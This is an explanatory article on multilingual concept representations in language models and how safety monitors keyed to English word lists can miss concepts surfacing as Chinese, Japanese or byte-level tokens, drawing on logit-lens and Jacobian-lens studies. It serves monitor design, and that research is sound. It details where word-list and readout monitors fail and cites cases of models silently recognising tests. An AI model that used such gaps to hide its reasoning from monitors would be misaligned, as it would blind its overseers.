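# Multilingual concepts inside language models, and what monitors keyed to English words miss

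## How models process many languages and where monitors look

A large language model continues a text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next piece and adding one piece. Developers train such models on many languages, usually with far more English than any other, and the same network can then answer in Korean or Swahili. Researchers find that these networks often use one internal representation of a concept for several languages. In many models, that representation is closest to English words, even when neither the question nor the answer contains any English.

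A safety monitor is separate software that checks a model for signs of trouble, such as a harmful request, a deceptive plan, or evidence that the model has recognised it is being tested. Some monitors search the text, or a readout of the model's internal numbers, for words on a list, which is usually in English. These monitors take little compute, and anyone can understand why they raised a flag, but they can miss a concept that appears in another language or script. How easily that happens depends first on the units in which a model processes text.

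### Tokens, bytes and scripts

A model processes text as tokens, which are units from a vocabulary that developers fix before training. A tokenizer first splits the text into these tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word, or a fragment of a single character. Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 3, released in 2025, has about 262,000.

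Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, and Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) describe the common byte-level version in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*. It starts from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. The program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges it into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. A frequent English word soon becomes one unit, while a word in a script that is rare in the sample may remain separate bytes. The method can represent text in any script because it starts from bytes, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will take few tokens.

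Scripts also differ in how many bytes each character takes. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) puts Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari characters at two or three bytes and Chinese characters at three or four. The Chinese character 准 takes three bytes, written 0xE5, 0x87 and 0x86 in hexadecimal, the notation programmers use for bytes. The character is one token if the model's vocabulary contains it; otherwise the model has to produce three tokens in a row, the first of which is the single byte 0xE5.

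In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted models, for example, to translate the French "préparation" into Chinese. The correct answer, 准备, begins with the byte 0xE5. The same byte begins the codes for 4,096 Unicode positions, including those of 准, 备 and 假 ("fake"). Someone who looks only at that step cannot tell whether the model has begun to write "prepare" or "fake".

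The share of words that tokenizers keep as a single token varies widely by language. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) ran 24 tokenizers on Wikipedia articles in 15 languages. Each tokenizer kept between 61% and 73% of English words whole, but only 7% to 20% of words in Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet with many accents. Most tokenizers kept fewer than 1% of Arabic words whole, partly because Arabic attaches articles, prepositions and pronouns to the word itself.

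The usual explanation for such gaps is a shortage of data. A model's training data contains plenty of text in high-resource languages but little in low-resource ones. Vocabularies tend to reflect this imbalance, and *EXECUTE* (2025) notes that high-resource languages are the ones that tokenizers represent well. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) trained a tokenizer with about 64,000 tokens on 101 languages. Short words in Ol Chiki, a script of eastern India, and in Tifinagh, a script of North Africa, still took exactly three tokens per character, because the tokenizer had learned almost no merges for either script.

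Data is only part of the cause, though. When Regmi and colleagues were building a tokenizer for Nepali, raising the Nepali share of the sample from 5% to 95% changed the token count by only 1.7%. The problem was a rule that cuts text into words before any merging starts. The rule defines a word as a run of letters, but Unicode classes Nepali vowel signs as marks, so the rule cut words at every vowel sign and the merges could never rejoin the pieces. Correcting the rule reduced the count from 4.78 tokens per word to 1.58. Among the most-downloaded text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face, Regmi and colleagues found the faulty rule in 63.3% of those they could classify. On the same set of translated sentences, the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 uses 6.57 tokens per Nepali word and 1.26 per English word. GPT-4o's tokenizer, which has the corrected rule, uses 2.32 and 1.23.

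Anyone building a word list has to check each word with the tokenizer, because the size of a language is a poor guide to whether a given word is one token. Chinese can be encoded compactly. Gubler measured 0.67 tokens per Chinese character for Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, so many of its tokens span two characters or more. Gubler also warns against comparing such figures between languages, since the unit is a word in one script and a character in another. By contrast, when *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) trained a 64,000-token vocabulary on Thai text with GPT-4o's word-cutting rule, 42,831 of the tokens mixed whole characters with pieces of others, and most of those would be unrecognisable as words in a list.

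Spelling variants add to the number of forms a word list must cover. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites the optional vowel marks in Arabic and Hebrew, the simplified and traditional forms of Chinese, and South Asian languages that people write in both their own script and Latin letters. Each variant is a different string of tokens. For example, the simplified Chinese 准备 is written 準備 in Japanese and traditional Chinese, so a list with only the first form would miss the second.

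### One prompt through the layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used simple prompts. One gives Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, including "neige" with 雪 and "montagne" with 山. It then gives the French word "fleur" and ends at the opening quotation mark of the missing translation. The correct next token is 花, "flower".

The smallest Llama-2 model has 32 layers, which are stages of computation that run one after another. Before the first layer, the model looks up each token of the prompt in a table and replaces it with a list of 4,096 numbers. Such a list, at one layer and one position in the text, is an activation. Each layer then computes an adjustment and adds it to the activation:

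$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the computation in that layer, which takes in the activations at position $i$ and all earlier positions. The model makes its prediction at the final quotation mark, where the starting activation holds little more than the identity of the punctuation mark. The information about flowers, and about the answer having to be Chinese, must therefore come from earlier positions through the $f_j$ terms. Because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, researchers call the running activation at each position a residual stream.

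After layer 32, the model uses the activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, to choose among 32,000 tokens. It multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for each token. This multiplies each number in a token's row by the matching number in the activation and adds the products to give the token's score. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, and 花 has the highest.

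"Flower" and 花 have separate rows in that matrix, so they get separate scores however close their meanings. If a vocabulary lacks a character, the matrix has no row for it, and the nearest thing is the row for its first byte. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 139 Chinese test words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, but a monitor has to handle whatever words appear.

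The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to activations from an intermediate layer to get a ranking of tokens before the model finishes its computation. This is possible because activations have the same length at every layer. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first corrects the activation for the average effect it would have on later outputs. On the "fleur" prompt, the logit lens shows the English "flower" at intermediate layers and 花 at later ones.

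Llama-2 produced this result after training on relatively little Chinese. Wendler and colleagues report that its training text was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Few people would call German or Chinese low-resource on the web as a whole, so the label only makes sense relative to a particular model. Still, the Chinese share came to 2.6 billion tokens, which was enough for Llama-2 to translate simple nouns.

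### Four kinds of monitor

Monitors can check a model's input text, its output text, or the activations in between.

| Monitor | What it examines | What raises a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Word filter | The text of a prompt or reply | A listed word occurs |
| Guard model | The text of a prompt or reply | A second model labels the text unsafe |
| Word list on a readout | Activations, converted to a ranking of tokens | A listed token ranks or scores highly |
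| Linear probe | Activations, as numbers | A weighted sum passes a set level |

The word filter, the oldest and simplest monitor, compares strings. A guard model is a language model that developers train to classify prompts or replies. It can recognise a threat that contains no suspicious word, but Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Linear Probes* that it requires a lot of computation on every request.

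Monitors inspect activations because a model may compute something that it never writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, playing an email assistant, comes across material for blackmail. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the Jacobian-lens readout before the model had written anything. The readout ranks tokens, so the obvious way to automate the inspection is to look for a fixed list of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this to detect whether a model has silently recognised a test. It scores a readout by the log of the probability on a listed group of tokens, averaged over layers 24 to 58.

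A linear probe uses the same activations but no words. In the version of Oldfield and colleagues, the program averages the activations over all tokens of a prompt into one list of numbers $z$ and computes

$$s = w_0 + z^{\top} w$$

where $w$ is a list of weights of the same length as $z$, and $w_0$ is a constant. A sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns $s$ into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The arithmetic is nearly identical to the scoring of a single token with the unembedding matrix, since both multiply an activation by a fixed list of weights. The difference lies in where the weights come from. For a token they belong to that token; for a probe, an algorithm fits them to examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless.

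A token-literal monitor raises a flag only when listed tokens appear or score highly. The word filter, which works on text, and the word list on a readout, which works on activations, are both token-literal. Guard models and linear probes are not token-literal, but they can still depend heavily on English if all their training examples were English. That is a different weakness and needs a different test.

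### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Most monitors give each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor flags the case. At a given threshold, recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

For example, a monitor might score 1,000 replies, 50 deceptive and 950 honest, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 40 of the deceptive replies and 19 of the honest ones, for a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags 45 deceptive replies and 95 honest ones, for a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The lower threshold catches five more deceptive replies but also raises 76 more false alarms, and whether that is worth it depends on who has to read them.

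Now suppose that 40 of the deceptive replies were in English and 10 in Chinese, and at the 0.5 threshold the monitor caught 39 of the English ones and 1 of the Chinese ones. Overall recall is still 80%, but it is 97.5% in English and 10% in Chinese, which nobody will notice unless they count the languages separately. Lowering the threshold may not close this gap. It helps only if the missed replies score higher than the honest ones, and a score that adds up English tokens may be no higher for a deceptive Chinese reply than for an honest one.

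### When "fake" surfaces as 假

A monitor that searches for the English word "fake" may miss the concept if the model represents it in a form that appears as 假, or as the Spanish and Italian "falso".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's account, describes a test that fed fabricated search results to Claude Opus 4.5. The readout filled with "fake", "injection", "fraud" and similar words, along with 假, the Chinese character for "fake". A monitor with a list of English words would have worked there because the English words were present too, but it would miss a case in which only 假 appeared.

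A word filter would then find nothing. A word list on a readout would check the score of "fake" but not of 假, which is in another row, so it would fire only if the English word also scored highly. Adding 假 to the list solves the problem if the model has a token for it. Otherwise, the entry to add would be 0xE5, the first byte of 假, and the monitor would also fire on the Chinese word for "prepare" (准备), which starts with the same byte.

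English has a milder form of the same problem. In the Anthropic paper's readouts, "blackmail" appears only as its first token, "black". Fragments can also help by accident. One of that paper's lists, for recognising tests, includes the fragment "fals", so a tokenizer that splits "falso" into "fals" and "o" would give the monitor a match.

Which word appears can also depend on the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) built two Jacobian lenses for the same model, one from English text and one from Chinese. On one prompt, the first gave "London" and the second gave 伦敦, the Chinese name of the city. At one layer of a Qwen model, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on 51% of prompts. A monitor that uses a list of English words could therefore flag an activation through one lens and miss the same activation through the other.

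## Reading a middle layer as words, and the language that appears

Two lenses can turn the same activation into different words because each lens is a calculation with its own assumptions. Those assumptions affect which words a monitor can find, and in which language.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no training. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ and treats it as if it had come out of the last layer:

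$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies to an activation just before unembedding. The method assumes that a direction meaning "flower" after the last layer also means "flower" at layer 20. This is roughly right near the end of the network, since each layer only adds to the activation. The assumption gets less accurate further back, and in early layers the top tokens are mostly noise.

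The J-lens estimates how directions change on the way. Imagine changing one number in the activation at layer $\ell$ by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of all such effects: the entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the change in number $i$ of the final activation per unit of change in number $k$ at layer $\ell$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds its lens from the average of this table:

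$$J_\ell = \underset{x,\;a,\;b \,\geq\, a}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial\, h_{\text{last}}(x, b)}{\partial\, h_\ell(x, a)}$$

The average runs over a set of sample texts $x$, the position $a$ of the change, and the positions $b$, from $a$ onwards, where its effect appears. For a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, $J_\ell$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and each layer has its own matrix. The readout multiplies the activation by this matrix and then continues as before:

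$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged, the result is the logit lens again.

A Jacobian computed on a single text would reflect both a concept and how the model uses it in that text. For example, a small push along an activation that represents France mostly raises the score of "Paris" in a sentence about capitals, and of "French" in a sentence about languages. Averaging the Jacobian over many texts cancels out these particular uses and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model produce the word "France", either immediately or later in the text.

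Anthropic's researchers averaged across 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens to build the J-lens. Ten sequences were enough for it to beat the other lenses they tried, and more gave modest improvements. They describe the sequences as "pretraining-like" and give no breakdown by language, though most of the text was presumably English. The variations they list include leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence and leaving out positions just before punctuation, but not changing the languages. These omissions matter to anyone who wants to monitor several languages, because lenses built from English and from Chinese text can disagree, as described above.

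A third instrument, the tuned lens, also corrects each layer, but it learns the correction. Training adjusts a matrix and a constant until the reading at that layer matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This makes the lens poorly suited to finding a latent language. If the model is about to write 花, training favors a lens that shows 花 at layer 20 too, even if the activation there is closer to "flower". Wendler and colleagues decided against the tuned lens because training it would remove the signal they were looking for.

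### Which lens finds a known word

To compare the three lenses, Anthropic's researchers wrote six sets of prompts that require a model to work out a known word on the way to its answer. For example, to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to work out "spider". The intermediate word is always a single token and appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens recovers the word at $k$ if it is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. The researchers computed the recovery rate for a range of values of $k$ and combined the rates into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the word first.

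The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step factual questions and associations, and large on the other four sets, which included the multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts.

One multilingual prompt asks in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside 大, and also the word "Chinese". In a comparison on a multilingual prompt, the logit lens also showed "opposite" and then "big" or "large", but the J-lens showed "Chinese" one layer earlier than the logit lens did. The readout can therefore contain the concept in English and, as a separate word, the language the model has to answer in.

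The difference between the two lenses depends mostly on depth. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, no lens gives meaningful words. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through, the J-lens begins to recover intermediate words, while the logit lens mostly does not. From about 62% to 92%, both work and their readings converge. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the token the model is about to write.

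The scoring rule counts a word if it appears at any layer, so it favours a lens that works at more depths. A monitor that reads only late layers would gain less from the J-lens than these scores suggest. The researchers call the logit lens very useful in practice, and nearly all the published evidence on latent language, starting with Llama-2, comes from it.

### How Wendler and colleagues measured latent language

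A lens produces tokens, and a token does not always belong to one language. For example, "an" is a word in English and part of many words in French and German. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by writing prompts that had only one sensible next word, and they knew in advance how each language writes that word.

They used three tasks. The translation task is the one with "fleur" and 花, described above. In the repetition task, the prompt shows four Chinese words, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a fifth word for the model to copy. The cloze task gives two solved examples, then a short description with a missing word for the model to fill in. One description is of an object used to play soccer and basketball, and the answer is "ball". GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in English, and the researchers translated them into the other languages.

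Chinese made the cleanest test because it has many single-token words and no spaces. The researchers translated the 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, into German, French and Russian and discarded every word that started with the same token as its English equivalent. A high score for the French "table", for instance, could indicate either French or English. That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

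With the Chinese words, the researchers could read off the probability of one token, but only 13% of the Russian words, 43% of the German and 55% of the French were single tokens. A longer word can also begin in several ways. A model might start "flower" with a token for the whole word, the same token with a space in front, or a fragment such as "fl". As Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) explain in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word:

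$$s(L) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{START}(w_L)} P(x_{n+1} = t \mid h)$$

Here $w_L$ is the correct word in language $L$, START is the set of tokens that can begin it, and $P(x_{n+1} = t \mid h)$ is the lens's probability for token $t$ given the activation $h$. The sum catches words that a single-token test would miss, but it also counts a short fragment when the model is about to produce a different word with the same beginning. The scores for two languages need not add up to 1, because most tokens belong to neither word.

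### Three phases and a "concept space"

All three sizes of Llama-2 showed the same pattern on the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, while that of the Chinese word rose slowly and then jumped in the last five layers. On the repetition task, the Chinese and English probabilities rose together. For the other languages, English still rose first on this task, though less clearly than on translation and cloze.

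Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization causes this difference. All the Chinese words had their own tokens, but most of the Russian words didn't, and the detour through English seemed weaker when the language had a single token for the word. If they are right, whether a word appears in English or in its own language depends partly on the tokenizer's vocabulary. However, the evidence is only a comparison between four languages, which differ in many other ways.

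The researchers looked more closely at the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, on translation into Chinese. They measured the entropy of the lens's output, meaning how widely it spreads probability over the vocabulary. An even spread over 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 15 bits, and an even spread over four tokens has 2 bits. They also measured what they call token energy, which is how close an activation lies to the rows of the unembedding matrix:

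$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(u_t, h)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row for token $t$ and $v$ is the number of tokens. The cosine is 1 or −1 if two lists of numbers point along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. The top of the fraction is the average squared cosine between the activation and a token, and the bottom is the same average for pairs of tokens. An energy of 100% would mean that the activation is as close to the tokens as they typically are to one another.

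| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Most probable language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space", where an activation represents the idea of a flower along with other information, such as the language of the answer. In their account, "flower" scores higher than 花 because the row for the English word lies closer to the concept, a result of training mostly on English text. In the last ten layers, the model moves to the word in the target language and drops the information it no longer needs. They reject the literal reading that the model translates the French word into English, works in English, and then translates the result into Chinese. They point out that in the English phase the activation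 is still mostly at right angles to all the tokens, so most of it has no bearing on which word scores highest.

The low token energy fits this account well but does not prove it. It shows how much of an activation the lens misses, but finding out what later layers do with that part takes the interventions described in the next section. A monitor with an English word list would cover whatever Llama-2 was processing if the model translated everything into English. But if English words are only the nearest labels for concepts, some concepts may have no good English label, and a model with different training may have different nearest labels.

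### Ordinary sentences, code and arithmetic

Word puzzles with a single right answer are very different from normal use. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pattern holds on ordinary text and in models other than Llama-2. They hypothesize that a model represents inputs with the same meaning similarly, whatever their form, and that the lens shows this shared representation as words in the model's main training language.

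The researchers first tested for the shared representation without translating it into words. They took 5,260 Chinese news sentences with professional English translations and compared the activations at the last token of the two versions. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.8. That figure alone means little, because they put every sentence into the same template, which could make unrelated sentences look alike too. But true translations were also more similar than mismatched pairs in the middle layers. This was true of Llama-2, Llama-3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has a fairly balanced mix of languages.

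Next, they applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. While Llama-3 read Chinese, its activations between layers 17 and 31 gave a higher probability to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. To estimate the language of a whole readout, and not just of one word, they used the frequency of each token in web text of each language:

$$p(L \mid h) \propto \sum_{w} p(L \mid w)\, p_{\text{lens}}(w \mid h)$$

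The term $p(L \mid w)$ is the chance that token $w$ comes from language $L$, assuming all languages are equally likely beforehand. A token that appears only in Chinese text counts fully towards Chinese, and the count for a token that many languages share is divided among them.

On 10,000 sentences, the English-dominant models favoured English in the middle layers when reading Chinese. When Baichuan-2 read English text, its middle layers were closest to Chinese tokens. An English word list could therefore miss a concept in Baichuan-2 even if both the prompt and the answer are in English.

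BLOOM had no clear latent language, and when Wu and colleagues looked at the closest tokens, most were symbols with no clear meaning. BLOOM still had similar activations for sentences with the same meaning, so the shared concept was there, but the lens did not turn it into readable words. Adding more languages to a word list would not help with such a model, but a linear probe might, because it uses the activations directly.

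The same pattern extends to inputs that are not human language. In a Python list such as `[1.0, 2.0,` the next token has to be a number or a space, but Llama-2's middle-layer activations were closer to the English word "and" than to the real next token. Wu and colleagues measured this at 6,923 commas in Python programs. They also looked at 540 arguments, the values in the brackets of a function call. In the early and middle layers, activations tended to be closer to the argument's name in the function's definition, such as "start" or "end", than to the value that the program needed, even though the name usually didn't appear in the prompt. They report similar trends for arithmetic, where Llama-3's activations were often closest to English words.

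An English word list could therefore work surprisingly well on code, at least in English-dominant models. But "and" at a comma is a general description of what comes next, less specific than a word that would identify malicious code. This study did not look for such words.

### Models that developers train mainly on other languages

The results from Baichuan-2 suggest that the training data determines the latent language. Zhong and colleagues tested this more widely by comparing Llama-2 with eight models that specialise in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Four of these were English-dominant models with further training on the specialised language, and the other four were trained from scratch on a mixture of languages.

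| Specialised language | Continued training (English / specialised share) | From scratch (English / specialised share) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow (10% / 90%) | LLM-jp-3 (45.8% / 48.6%) |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2 (0% / 100%) | Baichuan2 (undisclosed) |
| French | Claire-Mistral (0% / 100%) | Lucie (33.3% / 32.1%) |
| Arabic | SambaLingo-Arabic (25% / 75%) | Jais (59.0% / 29.4%) |

The percentages for continued training cover only the additional data. Underneath it lies a model that had already learned mostly from English.

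The researchers used 166 words in parallel versions and had to deal with words of several tokens. Instead of adding up possible first tokens, as Wendler and colleagues did, they calculated the probability of the whole word. They read the first token's probability at a given layer, fed the correct token into the model, read the second token's probability at the same layer, and multiplied the results:

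$$P(\text{word}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

This avoids counting a different word that starts with the same fragment, but it tends to give low probabilities to words that take many tokens. If each of six tokens has a probability of 0.8, the word's probability is only 0.26.

On cloze tasks in their own language, most of the models with continued training still favoured English in the middle layers, though the specialised language also appeared. The models trained from scratch mainly favoured their specialised language and used little English. One exception was the French model Lucie, which sometimes gave English a higher probability, probably because some of the English answers are also French words. The Arabic results are less certain because GPT-4 translated the Arabic words and the researchers could not check the translations properly.

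English was notably persistent. On translation tasks, Claire-Mistral showed little French in its middle layers, although its additional training was entirely in French. Anyone building a monitor for a locally adapted version of an English model should therefore expect to find both English and the local language, and should not rely on a label like "Japanese model" or "French model".

The translation tasks show most clearly how a word list can fail. When the researchers asked for the Chinese translation of the French "préparation", the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured the English fragment "prepar". Those of LLM-jp-3 favoured the Japanese word 準備, and those of Swallow showed both. A list covering French, Chinese and English would have missed the Japanese word.

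In both Japanese models, Japanese became more prominent in the later middle layers when the target language was Chinese, and in the earlier ones when the source was Chinese. This pattern was clearest in the models trained from scratch, where a latent language close to the source became prominent first, another close to the target replaced it, and the target language came last. Zhong and colleagues call this sequence a "Probabilistic Cascade". A monitor that reads only one layer may detect only one stage of it.

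The latent language may also influence which answer appears. When the researchers asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2's middle layers favoured English, and the model finally answered 英語, "English". Swallow and LLM-jp-3 arrived at the Japanese word for "Japanese" much earlier. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, a preliminary study by Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), reports a case where the final answer differed from the intermediate one. When Llama-2 was asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan, its middle layers favoured September, as in the United States, and April appeared only in the later layers. A word in a middle layer can be a translation of the final answer or an alternative that later layers replace, so a flag from a word list needs some caution too.

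The preliminary study also took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words and calculated the average change in Swallow's activations between layer 26, where English words ranked highest, and layer 40, the last layer. Adding this average change to an activation at layer 26 switched the top tokens from English to Japanese. The largest changes were in a few of the activation's 5,120 dimensions. These results suggest that a word's language is partly separable from its meaning, which fits the idea of a concept space.

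### Which words pass through English

All the tests so far used words the researchers had chosen, mainly nouns. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) instead let four models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Each model produced 720 sentences, and the researchers applied the logit lens to its internal layers to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared there.

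When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared inside the model as "water", "lake" and "sun", but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English. In Llama-3.1 and Aya-23, nouns and verbs often appeared in English this way, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. This is fairly good news for monitoring, because the words on a safety monitor's list are mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives.

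The share also depended on the model. The English equivalent appeared for 71% of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. The share fell as the number of training languages the researchers list for each model rose, from one for Gemma to five for Mixtral, eight for Llama and 23 for Aya. Schut and colleagues also propose that larger models rely less on English. Aya doesn't fit that explanation, since it had the lowest share with half as many parameters as Llama.

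These percentages do not measure the recall of an English-keyed monitor. They include grammatical words, which no one would put on a monitor's list, so the figure for nouns is probably higher. But they also count words that are the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, as passing through English, even though nobody can tell which language they belong to. A monitor also needs the English word to score above its threshold at the layers it reads, which is a stricter condition than appearing somewhere.

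The English word sometimes appeared surprisingly early. In one Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before Llama-3.1 wrote "kweken", the Dutch verb for it. A monitor that checks only the position just before each word could miss English words that appeared earlier.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make decisions about meaning in a space close to English. They reject the view that all languages share the space equally, partly because steering (covered in the next section) worked better with English words than with words in the output language. They also suggest that their disagreement with Wendler and colleagues may come from the tasks, since choosing one correct word is different from writing a sentence that could continue in many ways.

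More recent work has not settled the matter. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal predictions of reasoning models develop in much the same way across languages and broadly align with English. By contrast, *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that models gradually develop a small set of parameters that serve all languages, and questions whether they "think" in English.

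### Is latent language a product of the measurement?

Nobody can observe a latent language directly. The logit lens reads a middle layer using the unembedding matrix, which is trained only to turn final activations into output. The lens might favour English because English tokens are easier to reach from a middle layer. Bayazit and colleagues investigated this in September 2026 by applying several methods to the same activations and checking whether they gave the same language.

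They began with a controlled experiment close to the original, using Llama-2-7B, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, a more recent multilingual model. To measure how multilingual each model is, they used its score on exam-style questions in 44 languages. The scores were 27.7%, 40.1% and 53.1%, respectively. The models did copying, cloze and translation tasks, and the researchers again summed over possible first tokens. The translation task alone had 16,146 prompts in nine languages.

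The earlier result held for Llama-2, where English words often kept a relatively high probability across layers in translations between two other languages. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, where words in the target language gained probability earlier and led more consistently in the later layers. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, Bayazit and colleagues did not exclude words that share a first token with English, so some probability may count for two languages at once. This could blur the results for French or Spanish, but hardly those for Chinese or Arabic.

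They then used prompts without a known answer, taken from exam questions in ten non-English languages. They decoded short continuations from the middle layers and used a language-identification program to classify the language of each. The logit lens gave English even more weight than in the controlled case, while the tuned lens shifted probability towards the language of the question, as expected from a lens trained to match the final output.

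Their main alternative uses no words. For each layer and language, they collected activations from up to 100 prompts and fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with an average $\mu_L$ and a spread $\Sigma_L$. A new activation $h$ then gets a probability for each language according to how well it fits:

$$q(L) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_L,\Sigma_L)}{\sum_{K}\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_K,\Sigma_K)}$$

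The symbol $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the bell curve at $h$, and $K$ runs over all candidate languages. This set of Gaussians, which the researchers call a GMM (Gaussian mixture model), measures whether an activation resembles those the model produces when reading, say, French, not whether the activation would give a French word.

The GMM gave more weight to the language of the question, and less to English, than the logit lens did, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. The gap was largest for models of middling multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1, where the logit lens still favoured English but the GMM already favoured the language of the question. For Apertus, both methods gave little probability to English. When the GMM chose a language other than that of the prompt, it was almost always another non-English language in Apertus, but a mixture of English and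 other languages in Llama-2.

As training continued from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens, the two methods still rarely agreed on the leading language in either Apertus or the English-centred OLMo-2. Changing the subject of the questions made only a modest difference. So did instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, although the researchers had expected it to push the models towards English.

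These results weaken the claim that multilingual models generally work in English, but they don't show that the GMM is right and the logit lens wrong. The GMM was trained on activations from text in each language, so it should be good at detecting traces of the input language, which can persist while the model works with a shared concept. Script and tokenization could also leave traces that the GMM classifies as language. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for checking either method. They studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and left out very low-resource languages and experiments that change activations to test the effect.

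The earlier experiments still show what one can read from a model. In Llama-2, the lens shows "flower" before 花, and a monitor that uses the same lens can take advantage of this. For a monitor keyed to words, the concept must be decodable as a listed token, and whether English is also the model's working language in some deeper sense matters little. But the advantage shrinks in more multilingual models, and Bayazit and colleagues did not include the J-lens in their comparison, so their study gives no estimate for it. Anyone planning to run an English word list on the J-lens readout of a model like Apertus would first have to measure how often the English words appear.

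## Testing whether one concept serves several languages

When an English word ranks high in a readout, the activation lies close to that word, but later layers may not use that part of the activation. For example, when the logit lens gives "flower" at layer 20 of Llama-2, the model could be producing 花 from other parts of the same activation. The J-lens gives stronger evidence because it reflects average effects on outputs, but the word it shows may still play no part in the answer to a given prompt.

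Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the activation and let the model finish its computation. If the representation of English "big" helps produce a Chinese answer, replacing it with the representation of "long" should produce the Chinese word for "long". That result is strong evidence that the model uses the representation, particularly if an equally large change in another direction has no effect. A negative result is harder to interpret because the researchers may have changed the activation too little, chosen the wrong layer, or altered only one of several copies of the same information.

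### Moving an activation from one prompt to another

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a concept and its language can change independently in the 32-layer Llama-2. It used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another.

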